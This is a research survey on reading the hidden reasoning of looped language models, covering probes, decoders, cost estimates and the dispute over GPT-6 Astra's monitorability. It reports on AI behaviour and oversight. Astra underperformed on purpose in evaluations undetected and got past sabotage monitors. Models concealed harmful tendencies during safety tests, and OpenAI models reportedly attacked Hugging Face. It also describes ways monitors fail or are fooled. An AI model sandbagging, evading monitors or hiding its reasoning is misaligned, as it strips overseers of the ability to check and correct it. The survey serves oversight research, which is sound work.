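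A state's size still affects how much later loops can change its direction. In the models Sharma and Vu studied, the repeated layers calculate an update from the rescaled state and add it to the original one. Both example states would therefore get the same update, say (1, −1). This would change (3, 4) to (4, 3), turning it by about 16 degrees, but change (300, 400) to (301, 399), turning it by less than a fifth of a degree. Once a state has grown this large, further loops hardly change what the output layer receives.

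Sharma and Vu trained models with 44 million and 129 million parameters for four loops, without rescaling between loops. Even though the training loss covered every loop, the average length of the final state reached 39,207 in the smaller model and 56,051 in the larger. Removing the rescaling before the output kept the average length at 44 and 77, and a small penalty on size kept it at 17 and 22.

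The oversized states caused a halting rule based on the gap between the top two scores to stop the model after the first loop on every sequence. Stopping early did not make its predictions worse, because four loops predicted text no better than one. Someone monitoring this model might conclude that the questions were easy, when the later loops had lost most of their ability to change the answer.

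An ordinary probe multiplies the state by fixed weights, so if the state grows to 1,000 times as large, the probe's score can go far past any threshold fitted at an early loop. Rescaling the state first fixes this, but then the probe can't use any information the state's size might encode. Little seems to be lost in these models, because when Sharma and Vu reset each state to its size after the first loop, the prediction loss rose by at most 0.0055. The released Ouro models rescale the state between loops, which prevents this kind of growth.

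A stable size doesn't guarantee a readable state, however. *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models* (2026) reports that when researchers removed the rescaling between loops from released models, the states' size stayed within a factor of about two, but the answer was no longer linearly readable. Rescaling only every second loop lowered accuracy on a two-answer task from 64.2% to 49.6%, and rescaling every fourth loop or less often lowered it to zero.

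In *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, Lam-Muir (2026) tracked when an answer first becomes visible at the output. The model has 30 million parameters and learned 2,000 invented facts, which it had to combine in chains of one to ten links. The median loop at which the correct answer first ranked top was the first for one-link questions and the fourth for questions with nine or ten links. The correct answer's score relative to the best wrong answer typically jumped by six to ten points in a single loop, while most other loops changed the gap between the top two scores by less than one point.

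The intermediate links were not readable through the output vocabulary at any loop, so a person using the logit lens would see no sign of the chain before a sudden, confident answer. The model may still have computed the links. Lam-Muir did not use probes, which sometimes found nodes that the logit lens missed in Sesodia and colleagues' similar task. The evidence comes from one training recipe run with one random seed, and Lam-Muir did not test whether the sudden jump to the answer affects anything the model does later.

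Lam-Muir also had to withdraw an earlier interpretation. After the answer appeared, the state moved about twice as far per loop as before when measured by raw distance, but its direction changed only 6% as much. Nearly all the later movement was growth in the state's size, which the output layer ignores. A monitor that used raw distance to detect settling would therefore have wrongly indicated that the model had not settled.

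### Correct results that later loops erase

Overwriting creates a different problem. A decoder can read every state accurately and still mislead, because the model may later replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Li, Muhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured this on very hard Sudoku puzzles by decoding the whole board after each of 72 updates, where one update is a round of loops that applies 26 layers. TRM, an existing puzzle solver, passes only its latest state to the next loop. After 36 updates, it had filled 1.42 million empty cells correctly across the test puzzles. During the remaining 36, it changed 20.9% of those cells to a wrong digit at least once.

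TRM also lost whole solutions. Within five updates of solving a puzzle, its state was changing by only 3% per update, which a monitor could easily misclassify as finished. The changes then grew to 10% per update, and after 36 updates TRM had lost the solutions to 19.7% of the puzzles it had solved. A reading that the state has settled therefore needs to be tested over many more loops than it took to produce.

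Li and colleagues' alternative, InfiLoop, keeps a running summary of earlier outputs. If h is the summary and z is the latest output, the rule is

h_t = h_(t−1) + γ_t (z_t − h_(t−1))

where γ_t, between 0 and 1, is how far the summary moves towards the new output. The model calculates it from a learned score for that output. InfiLoop overwrote 2.4% of correct cells over the same period and kept every puzzle it had solved.

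On a fixed sample of puzzles, its accuracy rose from 90.9% at 1,872 layers to 92.4% at 3,744 and 92.74% at 24,960. The paper's "effective steps" are layers, so 24,960 of them correspond to 960 updates. Most of the gain comes early, but the small gain after 3,744 layers means the model is still changing some boards. Training used at most 504 layers per puzzle, so a decoder fitted within that range would have to work at about 50 times the depth. TRM's decline is less certain than its overwriting. Its accuracy fell from 62.2% to 58.1% in one experiment, but it scored 83.65% at 24,960 layers in another comparison from the same paper.

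InfiLoop's step size γ could be useful to a monitor. It averaged about 0.40 while the model was searching, jumped to 0.91 on the update that completed the puzzle, and then fell to 0.56. On puzzles the model failed to solve, γ stayed low. The signal may be this clean because the model was trained on puzzles with a single correct solution, and nobody has shown that it would work for an open-ended plan.

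The summary also makes single states harder to interpret. With γ at 0.40, the latest output makes up 40% of the summary, the one before it 24% and the one before that about 14%. If successive outputs place different digits in a cell, a decoder could show several candidates at once, and a reader could mistake successive guesses for hypotheses held in parallel. Reading z as well as h would help to tell the two apart.

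Intervention tests also become harder in long runs. When Li and colleagues changed TRM's state by 0.01%, the difference between the changed and original runs grew to about the size of the state itself within 12 updates. Since almost any edit to such a model eventually changes the state, a large effect is weak evidence of what the edit targeted. Huginn has the opposite problem. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, adding noise 50 times as large as Huginn's starting state barely affected the quality of its answers, because the model receives the question again at every loop. An edit to an early loop could lose its effect in the same way, even if the reading behind it was right.

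### Scoring a decoder at loops it has not seen

A test of coverage should fit the decoder at some loop counts, score it at others and report the worst result. If R is the set of loop counts the model may use, the score is

worst error = the largest miss rate or false-alarm rate at any r in R

Suppose a decoder fitted at loops 8 and 16 misses 5% of intermediate results at both of those loops, 10% at loop 12 and 65% at loop 64. Its average miss rate across the four loops is about 21%, but a person using it to read the model at loop 64 would miss most of the intermediate results.

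The choice of R should match how people will run the model, including any depth beyond its training range. Outsiders couldn't make this choice for GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI has not disclosed a loop count. The test loop counts should include odd and even numbers, to catch a state that alternates from one loop to the next. They should also include counts between and beyond those used for fitting. Some runs should let earlier tokens stop at different loops. The problems need known intermediate results, as in Sesodia's circuits, and the fitting data should contain none of the test problems.

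A second decoder, fitted separately at each test loop, would help explain why the original fails. If the second decoder succeeds at loop 64 where the original fails, the information is still there in a different form. If both fail, the model may have overwritten the information, or neither decoder may be able to read it. Running both decoders with and without rescaling the states would show whether growth in the states' size causes the failures.

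Researchers should separately score how well the decoder detects that a computation has settled. Each time the decoder indicates that the model has finished, they should keep the model running to the largest count in R and record whether the answer changes. On TRM, a rule based on small state changes could seem very accurate when checked over five more updates, yet fail on a fifth of solved puzzles when checked over 36.

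Reporting the error at the worst loop count can mislead, because with 20 loop counts and only 50 problems at each, one count will probably look bad by chance. To correct for this, researchers can find the worst count on half of the problems and measure its error again on the other half.

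## What reading costs as reasoning gets longer

The experiments described so far involved short computations. Coconut and CODI usually produce six latent thoughts per problem, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe were able to use three edited questions for every candidate step. A model in everyday use may run several loops on each of thousands of tokens, which leaves far more states to decode, claims to test and output to review.

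### A simple cost model

Suppose a recurrent-depth model produces T tokens with r loops each, and researchers check c claims per token, such as "this state holds 40, and the answer depends on it". They face three costs:

- **Decoding** turns hidden states into readings. With one state per loop, there are rT states.
- **Validating** tests the claims by intervention. There are cT claims, and each needs at least one edited run.
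- **Reviewing** means that a person or a program examines the readings. If the decoder writes w words per state, there are wrT words.

Decoding and reviewing grow in proportion to T. Validating grows faster, because an edit at one token can change everything after it. In *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026), for example, researchers who swap one latent state recompute all the later ones. If a token pass is the full computation for one token, an edit at the first token takes T token passes and an edit at the last takes one. With c edits at every token, the total is

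c × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = cT(T + 1)/2 ≈ cT²/2

Doubling the length of the reasoning therefore doubles the cost of decoding but quadruples the cost of validating.

A hypothetical model has 7 billion parameters, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. It produces 10,000 tokens, looping through all its layers four times for each token. One FLOP is an addition or multiplication, and a GFLOP is a billion of them. Each loop uses every parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so it takes about 14 GFLOP per token.

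| Task | Calculation | Result | Multiple of the original run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model | 4 × 14 GFLOP | 56 GFLOP per token | 1 |
| Logit lens after every loop | 4 × 2 × 4,096 × 128,000 | 4.2 GFLOP per token | 0.075 |
| Language decoder, 50 words per state | 4 × 50 × 14 GFLOP | 2,800 GFLOP per token | 50 |
| Three edits per token, each replayed to the end | 3 × 10,000² / 2 | 150 million token passes | 15,000 |

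The language decoder in this example is as large as the model but has no loops, and it writes one token per word. The ratio of its compute to the model's equals the number of words it writes per state, because adding loops increases the compute for the run and the decoding in the same proportion.

Some of these assumptions understate the compute needed for reading relative to running the model, and others overstate it. The lens figure covers only one state per loop. If the model has 32 layers and researchers apply the lens after each of them in every loop, the lens uses 134 GFLOP per token, more than twice as much as the model. The model's figure leaves out attention to earlier tokens, which would add about a fifth to the run's compute on average at this length.

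Many looped models, like Huginn, repeat only part of their stack, so each extra loop takes less compute, as *One Model to Loop Them All* (2026) points out. In *Looping Deeper Without Growing the KV Cache* (2026), a 40-layer model with eight loops ran 4.15 times as many layers per token as it did with one, and took 3.95 times as long. If the model in the example repeated only half its layers, it would use 35 GFLOP per token, and the same decoder would use 80 times as much compute as the model.

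The validation figure is based on one edit per claim. Running three edited questions per claim, each from the beginning, would raise it from 15,000 to 90,000 times the compute of the original run. But one edited question can check every step that depends on the changed number, so researchers could share runs between claims. They could also replay only the next 100 tokens after each edit, which would reduce the total to about 300 times the original run's compute but miss any effect that appears later.

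### How much there is to review

A person would still have to read the output. In the example, the decoder writes 50 words for each of 40,000 states, or 2 million words. At 250 words a minute, one response would take 133 hours to review.

Shorter readings would help only if a state contains little worth reporting. In the smallest GPT-2, one written token can carry at most log₂(50,257), or about 15.6 bits. A hidden state consists of 768 numbers at 32 bits each, so it can hold at most 24,576 bits, about 1,575 times the limit for a token.

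Neither bound measures how much information a model uses. A written token carries 15.6 bits only if every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. The token "30" after "10 × 3 =" carries almost no information. A hidden state reaches its bound only if every bit of every number matters independently. Changing the last few digits of a number usually doesn't affect the output, and a state can repeat much of what the previous one held. Coconut's arithmetic depended on only about a sixth of the directions in its thoughts.

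Fifty GPT-2 tokens can carry at most 780 bits, about 3% of the state's maximum, so a short reading could leave out most of the state's information. If a model used most of the state's capacity, a complete reading would need at least 1,575 tokens per state, which is far too long for anyone to review. If it used only a few hundred bits, 50 tokens might be enough.

### What monitoring has cost in practice

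Probes add very little computation when the model has already produced the states they read. In the example, a linear probe needs about 8,000 FLOP per state, so reading all four loops takes less than a millionth of the run's computation. Probes also added little computation when measured on real models. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, monitored a 32-billion-parameter model for harmful responses. A separate 4-billion-parameter model that read the text needed about 760,000 times as much extra computation as a probe. The text monitor caught 94.8% of harmful responses as the model wrote them, compared with 91.3% for the probe, but it also raised false alarms on 5.8% of safe responses, compared with 1.7% for the probe.

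In a test of harmful prompts in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), probes did better than much larger language models used as monitors, so text monitors aren't always more accurate.

The probe loses its advantage if the states weren't saved, because recovering them takes another pass through a model, as Guan and colleagues note. Saving them is feasible, at least at one state per loop. At two bytes per number, the 40,000 states in the example take up about 330 megabytes. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports that capturing one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model caused no measurable delay with one request at a time and a 0.067% delay with eight.

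Many probes can run at once. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) built classifiers that apply a few logical rules to features of the hidden states. With 1,000 of them running on a model, the server kept 97% to 98% of its normal throughput. The classifiers averaged 80.5% accuracy across 24 tasks.

Decoders that write sentences need much more compute. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a decoder trained together with a second model whose task is to rebuild the hidden state from the decoder's text. The decoder writes hundreds of tokens per state, and Anthropic considers it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript or for large-scale monitoring during training. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports that the versions released for open models average 130 tokens per state.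 At that length, the decoder in the example would use 130 times as much compute as the model, instead of 50 times.

The most relevant measurement for latent reasoning comes from Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*. They trained a small reader on CODI's latent thoughts to answer four kinds of question:

- Will the model's final answer be correct?
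- Would its answer be correct if it stopped now?
- Which of four candidates will be its final answer?
- Does a given number appear in the reference solution?

On CODI with GPT-2, the reader picked the final answer 76.1% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a language decoder with 1.7 billion parameters. The reader used 437 to 648 times less computation than the decoder and was 19 to 80 times faster.

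That is little compute compared with the language decoder but not compared with GPT-2, since each question took 0.6 to 0.9 times as much as one GPT-2 step. Asking one question after each of CODI's six thoughts would add 60% to 90% to the compute used for latent reasoning, and asking all four would add 240% to 360%. These percentages should fall for larger models if the reader can stay small. However, the reader only answers questions that someone has prepared. It can estimate whether 40 is in the reference solution, but it can't detect an unexpected step that no question covers.

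### Reading only some of the states

The simplest way to save money is to decode fewer states. In the example, decoding only 1% of them cuts the decoder's cost from 50 times that of the original run to half that of the original run, and cuts the review time from 133 hours to 80 minutes.

A small sample will usually miss a brief step. If a step occupies k states and researchers read a random 1% of all states, the probability that they miss the step completely is about 0.99^k.

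| States the step occupies | Chance of missing all of them (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 95.1 |
| 20 | 81.8 |
| 100 | 36.6 |
| 300 | 4.9 |

Suppose a model takes five states to settle on a plan to mislead the user, and the plan can't be read from any later state. Researchers would have to decode about 45% of all states for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the five. Random sampling works better for studying many responses than for checking a single one. If one response in 1,000 contains such a plan, a 1% sample of the states in a million responses would catch about 50 of the 1,000 cases, enough to show that the problem exists but not to stop most instances.

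Choosing states well can help a lot. Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million explanations, one for every token in four sets of transcripts, and asked another language model whether each explanation was about the threat under audit. They counted an audit as successful if at least one explanation was about the threat, then tested how many audits would still succeed with only 5% of the tokens explained. The table gives this success rate as a percentage of the rate with every token explained.

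| Transcripts | Chosen by chat structure | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | 99.5 | 76.1 |
| Models hiding a secret word | 95.8 | 59.4 |
| Attempts to extract an access code | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Lying and honest answers | 81.3 | Not given |

The chat-structure method learned which parts of a conversation tend to give relevant explanations, such as the markers just before the model's reply. It usually did better than methods based on the model's own computation. Choosing tokens at random worked perfectly on the access-code transcripts because most of their tokens gave relevant explanations.

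These results may be too optimistic for latent reasoning. The transcripts were short, with median lengths of 74 to 264 tokens, and an explanation counted if it was on the right topic, even if it was false. Chat structure also doesn't help in choosing among the loops of a single token, or among latent thoughts between the same two markers.

Sampling also removes a useful check on the decoder. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) cites evidence that claims recurring at neighbouring tokens are more reliable than claims that appear only once. When Torrielli's team required three relevant explanations instead of one, the success rate with 5% of tokens sampled fell to 78.5% for injected instructions and 56.8% for secret words.

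### Using cheap probes to trigger costly checks

Researchers can run a probe on every state and use the more compute-intensive decoder only on the states the probe flags. If the probe flags 2% of the states in the example, the decoder uses about as much compute as the original run.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested this arrangement on requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to a language model. The combination made fewer weighted errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports a smaller saving, with equal performance at a half to a third of the cost.

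The decoder processes only the steps that the probe flags. If the probe flags 90% of harmful steps and the decoder recognises 90% of those, the system catches 81%. Lowering the probe's threshold would flag more of the harmful steps, but it would also give the decoder and the reviewers more to examine.

The human review workload is hard to predict. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* used a threshold that should have kept false alarms on one set of agent tasks below 10%, but the actual rate was 18.7%. Someone who had planned for 10% would have had nearly twice as many false alarms to review as expected. The study did not measure the cost of human review.

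A probe may also react to something other than the step that matters. Wang and colleagues' reader was good at predicting which problems CODI would get right, but it could hardly rank continuations of the same problem, where its correlation with their true success rates was only about 0.1. A trigger based on this reader would probably flag difficult questions and miss the thought that went wrong.

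Compressing states reduces the work of reading them, but it can also hide changes from the reader. In another experiment, Wang's team read messages that one model passed to another as internal states. The reader first compressed each message with a fixed linear map, so it couldn't detect changes in the directions that the map discarded. It normally caught 93.1% of substituted messages, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. But when attackers who knew how the reader worked changed a message by 1% of its size, they could both make the receiving model give the answer they wanted and pass the check about 70% of the time. The discarded directions explain only part of this, because the attacks also worked when they weren't confined to those directions.

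### Validating a decoder once

Researchers can also test a decoder thoroughly before deployment and then trust its readings. Suppose they test 1,000 claims from runs like the one in the example, with three edits for each. The average replay covers 5,000 tokens, so the tests take 15 million token passes, the same number as 1,500 ordinary runs. Spread over a million responses, this adds 0.15% to the computation for each.

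Nobody tests the readings that people later rely on. Even if all 1,000 tested claims pass, the true error rate could be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. With three claims per token, a 10,000-token response contains 30,000 claims, so up to 90 of them could be wrong.

That calculation also assumes that later inputs resemble the test cases. Kramár's team trained probes on prompts of under 10,000 tokens and tested them on prompts usually close to a million tokens long. A linear probe missed 13.7% of attacks in short prompts and 99.1% in long ones, a failure that tests on short prompts would not have revealed. A probe that used the strongest signal in any short stretch of text missed only 3.0% of the attacks in long prompts. Training another probe on long prompts also worked, at 22 times the training cost. Similarly, a decoder validated at some loop counts can fail at others.

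Changes to the model are another reason to test again, though there is some evidence that decoders still work after small changes. Torrielli's team used the released decoders, without further training, on models fine-tuned to hide a secret word. The explanations named the model's secret word at 14% to 27% of tokens. At tokens where the text was the same for every model, they rarely named another model's word. This kind of fine-tuning changes a model much less than a new training run would.

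Spot checks can reduce the risk with less compute than full validation. Three edits for one randomly chosen claim take about 15,000 token passes, or one and a half ordinary runs. Checking one claim per 100 responses would add 1.5% to the total compute. A deployment with a million responses would produce 10,000 tested claims, all from real use.

### Having another model review the readings

If people can't read 2 million words, another language model might. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives a formula for what such a reviewer costs:

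cost = (input price × tokens read) + (output price × samples × tokens written)

The number of samples is how many times the reviewer judges the same material, since averaging several judgements makes the score steadier. In the example, a reviewer the size of the model but without loops would need 14 GFLOP for each of the 2 million words. This adds another 50 times the compute of the original run, as much as writing the readings took. A reviewer that reread all the earlier readings whenever a new one arrived would need far more compute, because the number of words it read would grow with the square of the length of the reasoning.

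Automated review saves people's time but adds another set of errors. The reviewer can't find a plan that the decoder left out, and it may accept one that the decoder invented. Anthropic notes that its decoder sometimes makes false claims about the text, which are easy to check against the transcript, but that false claims about the model's reasoning are harder to catch. In Torrielli's study, the automated judge saw each explanation alone and answered a fixed yes-or-no question, so it couldn't tell whether the explanation was true. A reviewer that can also see the transcript and request an intervention on a suspicious state could catch more of these errors. Testing each claim with three edits would take the equivalent of one and a half ordinary runs.

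## From small experiments to deployed models

Most of the latent-reasoning models in these experiments have between 0.1 and 8 billion parameters, and some have fewer than 30 million. Companies would use a decoder on much larger models, which may have learned latent reasoning in a different way. Either difference could change the decoder's results.

### What changed between GPT-2 and Llama

The best evidence on model size comes from experiments that used both GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, which has about ten times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2. Several GPT-2 findings did not hold on Llama, where Coconut's arithmetic answers depended on far fewer of its thoughts and CODI's strict alternation between thoughts disappeared. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's success in verifying Coconut's steps fell by up to 49 points, but their results for CODI changed much less. The way a model learned latent reasoning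 may therefore matter as much as its size. Llama also has a different vocabulary and learned from far more text than GPT-2, so size may not explain the changes at all.

Larger models could be easier to read in one respect. The idealised formula for superposed hypotheses gives a limit of about 35 candidates for GPT-2 small, and about 174 for a model with a state of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. But larger models can also do more in one pass. Sesodia and colleagues' small models already merged several hops into one loop when each loop had eight layers. Larger models may also have more backup routes to an answer, which would make removal tests harder to interpret.

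### Models that learned from written solutions

A more serious concern is that Coconut and CODI both learned from written solutions, so their thoughts may contain readable numbers such as 30 and 40 because the training text contained those numbers in that order. Liang and Pan found direct evidence of this in CODI, where the stepwise traces disappeared when the model no longer learned to write out its steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their method could fail on a model that learned latent reasoning during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text.

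Huginn and Ouro learned that way, and nobody matched their loops to written steps. The evidence that Huginn's intermediate results are readable is still anecdotal. Sesodia and colleagues' models are more encouraging, because probes could read much of the route even though the models were trained without supervision on the intermediate nodes. The logit lens was less successful. A model that develops its own intermediate states may keep them in a form that a probe can learn to read but that doesn't resemble words. Researchers can fit such a probe only if they already know the right answers for thousands of examples.

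A good test would give a pretrained looped model problems whose steps have only one possible order, such as Liang and Pan's chains of multiplication. Researchers would look for the intermediate results in the model, fine-tune a copy on written solutions, and then look in the copy with the same kinds of decoder. If the intermediate results were readable only in the copy, the written solutions probably put them there. If they were readable in both, the findings from Coconut and CODI would be more likely to apply to models that learned without such solutions. Pretraining text also contains worked solutions, so a stricter version would remove those and retrain the model. Retraining a model like Ouro would mean processing trillions of tokens again, so researchers would probably have to start with a much smaller one.

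### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra, which was released two days later. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, attributes the report to an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. Recurrent depth would let the model do more of its reasoning internally before writing anything, which makes a smaller and cheaper model more capable.

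Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth is the number of operations the model can perform in sequence before it has to write a token. GPT-4, from 2023, could not do much in one pass, so Pachocki's figure suggests that Astra still has to write down a lot of its reasoning. He did not deny that the model uses recurrence. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, and that Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later.

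The factor of two doesn't determine how many loops a decoder would have to work across, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth or Astra's loop count. Suppose that GPT-4 had 100 layers and Astra applied 200 in sequence. Astra could reach 200 by running 20 layers once and 60 layers three times, or by running 20 layers once and six layers 30 times. A decoder would have to work across three loops in the first case and 30 in the second.

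Models of the same depth can also differ in how much they can work out internally. In the Ouro team's experiment on modular arithmetic, three layers looped four times did far better than twelve separate layers, which have the same depth. Those were small models on an artificial task, and twelve separate layers may do better on other tasks. Still, directly measuring what Astra can solve without writing out its reasoning would give better evidence of what it can work out internally than its depth does.

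Before Pachocki replied, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had written that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had written that, if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, gave Kahn a practical reason for concern. After several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the company Hugging Face in July, reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to reconstruct what had happened.

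Hashim reports that Pachocki's reply did not fully reassure critics. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. If other companies copied and extended the technique, a later model might write down almost none of its reasoning. Pachocki's figure doesn't address this objection, because the objection doesn't depend on Astra's depth. The critics could also point to his own earlier position. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect the monitoring of written reasoning, and Pachocki was a co-author, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

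### Why Astra is harder to monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirmed that Astra's written reasoning is a less dependable guide than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The card also describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and less likely overall to violate security restrictions, so the evasion results mainly show what the model can do when asked.

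The control score rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra, according to the news site Forkast. Six months earlier, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had presented low scores across frontier models as reassuring.

OpenAI has seen no evidence of steganography, in which a model would hide reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. It infers that the risk may mostly be limited to tasks that need less reasoning, because a model without a hidden code can conceal only what it can work out internally and must write down the rest. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical essay on LessWrong, calls some of the system card's claims unjustified, including those about steganography. Failing to find a code doesn't prove that a model can't use one. Even if OpenAI is right, a model that gets better at reasoning without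 writing could conceal its reasoning on harder tasks.

The cause is disputed. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, another LessWrong essay, OpenAI attributes the decline to greater capability and rules out architectural changes and direct training pressure on the chain of thought. The essay objects that OpenAI did not consider changes in the pretraining data, which may now include many descriptions of how AI companies monitor their models.

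Raschka also doubts that looping is responsible. He argues that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, backtracks less and so needs a shorter written chain. He notes that Luna, another model in the GPT-5.6 family, used 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concluded that Sol was harder to interpret. However, shorter chains can't be the whole explanation, because The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as saying that Astra's monitorability is significantly lower than Sol's "across most output token lengths". Raschka's narrower point, that no public evidence ties the decline to looping, still holds.

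In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gives three reasons for the wider trend. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. They are better at manipulating their own reasoning. They have also become much more capable without any written reasoning, thanks to better pretraining.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on 10 November 2026, examined these influences using two indirect measures of how hard a model would be to monitor. These were how well the model solves problems without a chain of thought and how well it controls its chain of thought when it writes one. A model that scores high on both could solve a problem internally and write down something else.

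The researchers found that some architectural changes and lower perplexity in the base model improve reasoning without written steps. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 4, for example, is equivalent to choosing among four equally likely tokens, and pretraining is largely meant to lower it. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The researchers call their measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies, but conclude that together they suggest models become harder to monitor through written reasoning as they grow more capable.

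draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, also finds a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what its fine-tuned versions can do without written reasoning. The post asks every frontier laboratory to publish how perplexity relates to the length of task its models can complete without writing, as OpenAI has done. A correlation across models can't show how much of the improvement comes from perplexity itself, since better models usually differ in several ways at once.

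The November result makes architecture a plausible contributor to the decline, but it doesn't contradict OpenAI's account of Astra, because some architectural changes could help models reason internally without having caused this decline. To measure the effect, OpenAI would have to compare Astra with a version without loops, trained on the same data with the same amount of computation.

The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before release, sees a decline in monitorability beyond OpenAI's models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. If better pretraining is one of the causes, decoders for latent reasoning will matter even for models without loops.

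The table summarises the evidence on Astra.

| Question | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Does it repeat layers? | Reportedly, in part of the model | Anonymous source; Pachocki did not deny it |
| How deep is its computation? | Within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's statement, without a layer count |
| How many loops does it run? | Unknown | OpenAI has not disclosed it |
| Does the number vary by token? | Unknown | OpenAI has not disclosed it |
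| Is it harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol? | Yes, through its written reasoning | OpenAI's own evaluations |
| Did looping cause the decline? | OpenAI rules it out | No public comparison with a version without loops |

### Reading unwritten words in Claude

Ordinary language models already do some latent reasoning. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* gives an example in which Qwen, an open model, is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Qwen answers correctly without writing any steps, so it presumably identifies the spider internally first. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) built a decoder for such unwritten words and used it on Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their work is the main example of reading intermediate content in a model that the public uses.

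Unlike the logit lens, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, first estimates what the remaining layers would do to a state. Let h_(ℓ,t) be the hidden state after layer ℓ at token position t. The derivative of a final state with respect to h_(ℓ,t), called a Jacobian, is a grid of numbers that records how much each number in the final state would move if each number in h_(ℓ,t) changed slightly. Gurnee and colleagues average these grids:

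J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final,t') / ∂h_(ℓ,t), over all t, all t' ≥ t and 1,000 prompts

They then use the average in place of the remaining layers:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W × norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here W is the model's output matrix, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. If J_ℓ left every state unchanged, the formula would reduce to the logit lens.

The average covers later positions because a model may represent a word at one position and write it much later. It covers many prompts because a state's effect depends on the task. In the question about legs, a state that represents a spider may push the model towards "eight", while in a story it may push the model towards "web". Averaging should cancel most of these task-specific effects and keep the general tendency to say "spider".

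When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five while following an instruction to introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. In other examples, the lens showed that the model had noticed a bug in some code and a malicious instruction hidden in search results. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". These readings are closer to what an overseer wants to know than the intermediate results of a sum.

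Gurnee and colleagues supported the readings with several interventions. One swaps two words inside a state. Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction, and the edit exchanges the state's components along two of these directions, leaving everything perpendicular to both unchanged. If the state before the answer about legs had a component of 0.8 for "spider" and 0.1 for "ant", the swap would make them 0.1 and 0.8. If the model reasons with this content, it should then answer six instead of eight. This is a much more specific test than replacing the whole state, because it changes only the content identified in the reading.

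Another intervention suppresses the J-space, the part of the state that a small number of these word directions can account for. With it suppressed, Claude still wrote fluently and understood its input, but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. Because Claude remained fluent, general damage is a less likely explanation for the struggles. But the intervention suppressed the J-space as a whole, so the result can't establish that any particular word in it was a correct reading.

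The remaining experiments are the most relevant to oversight. The lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" when Claude was in a safety evaluation, and removing those representations could bring out harmful tendencies that the model had concealed. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it. The lens then showed words such as "honest" and "integrity", and removing their representations largely reversed the improvement.

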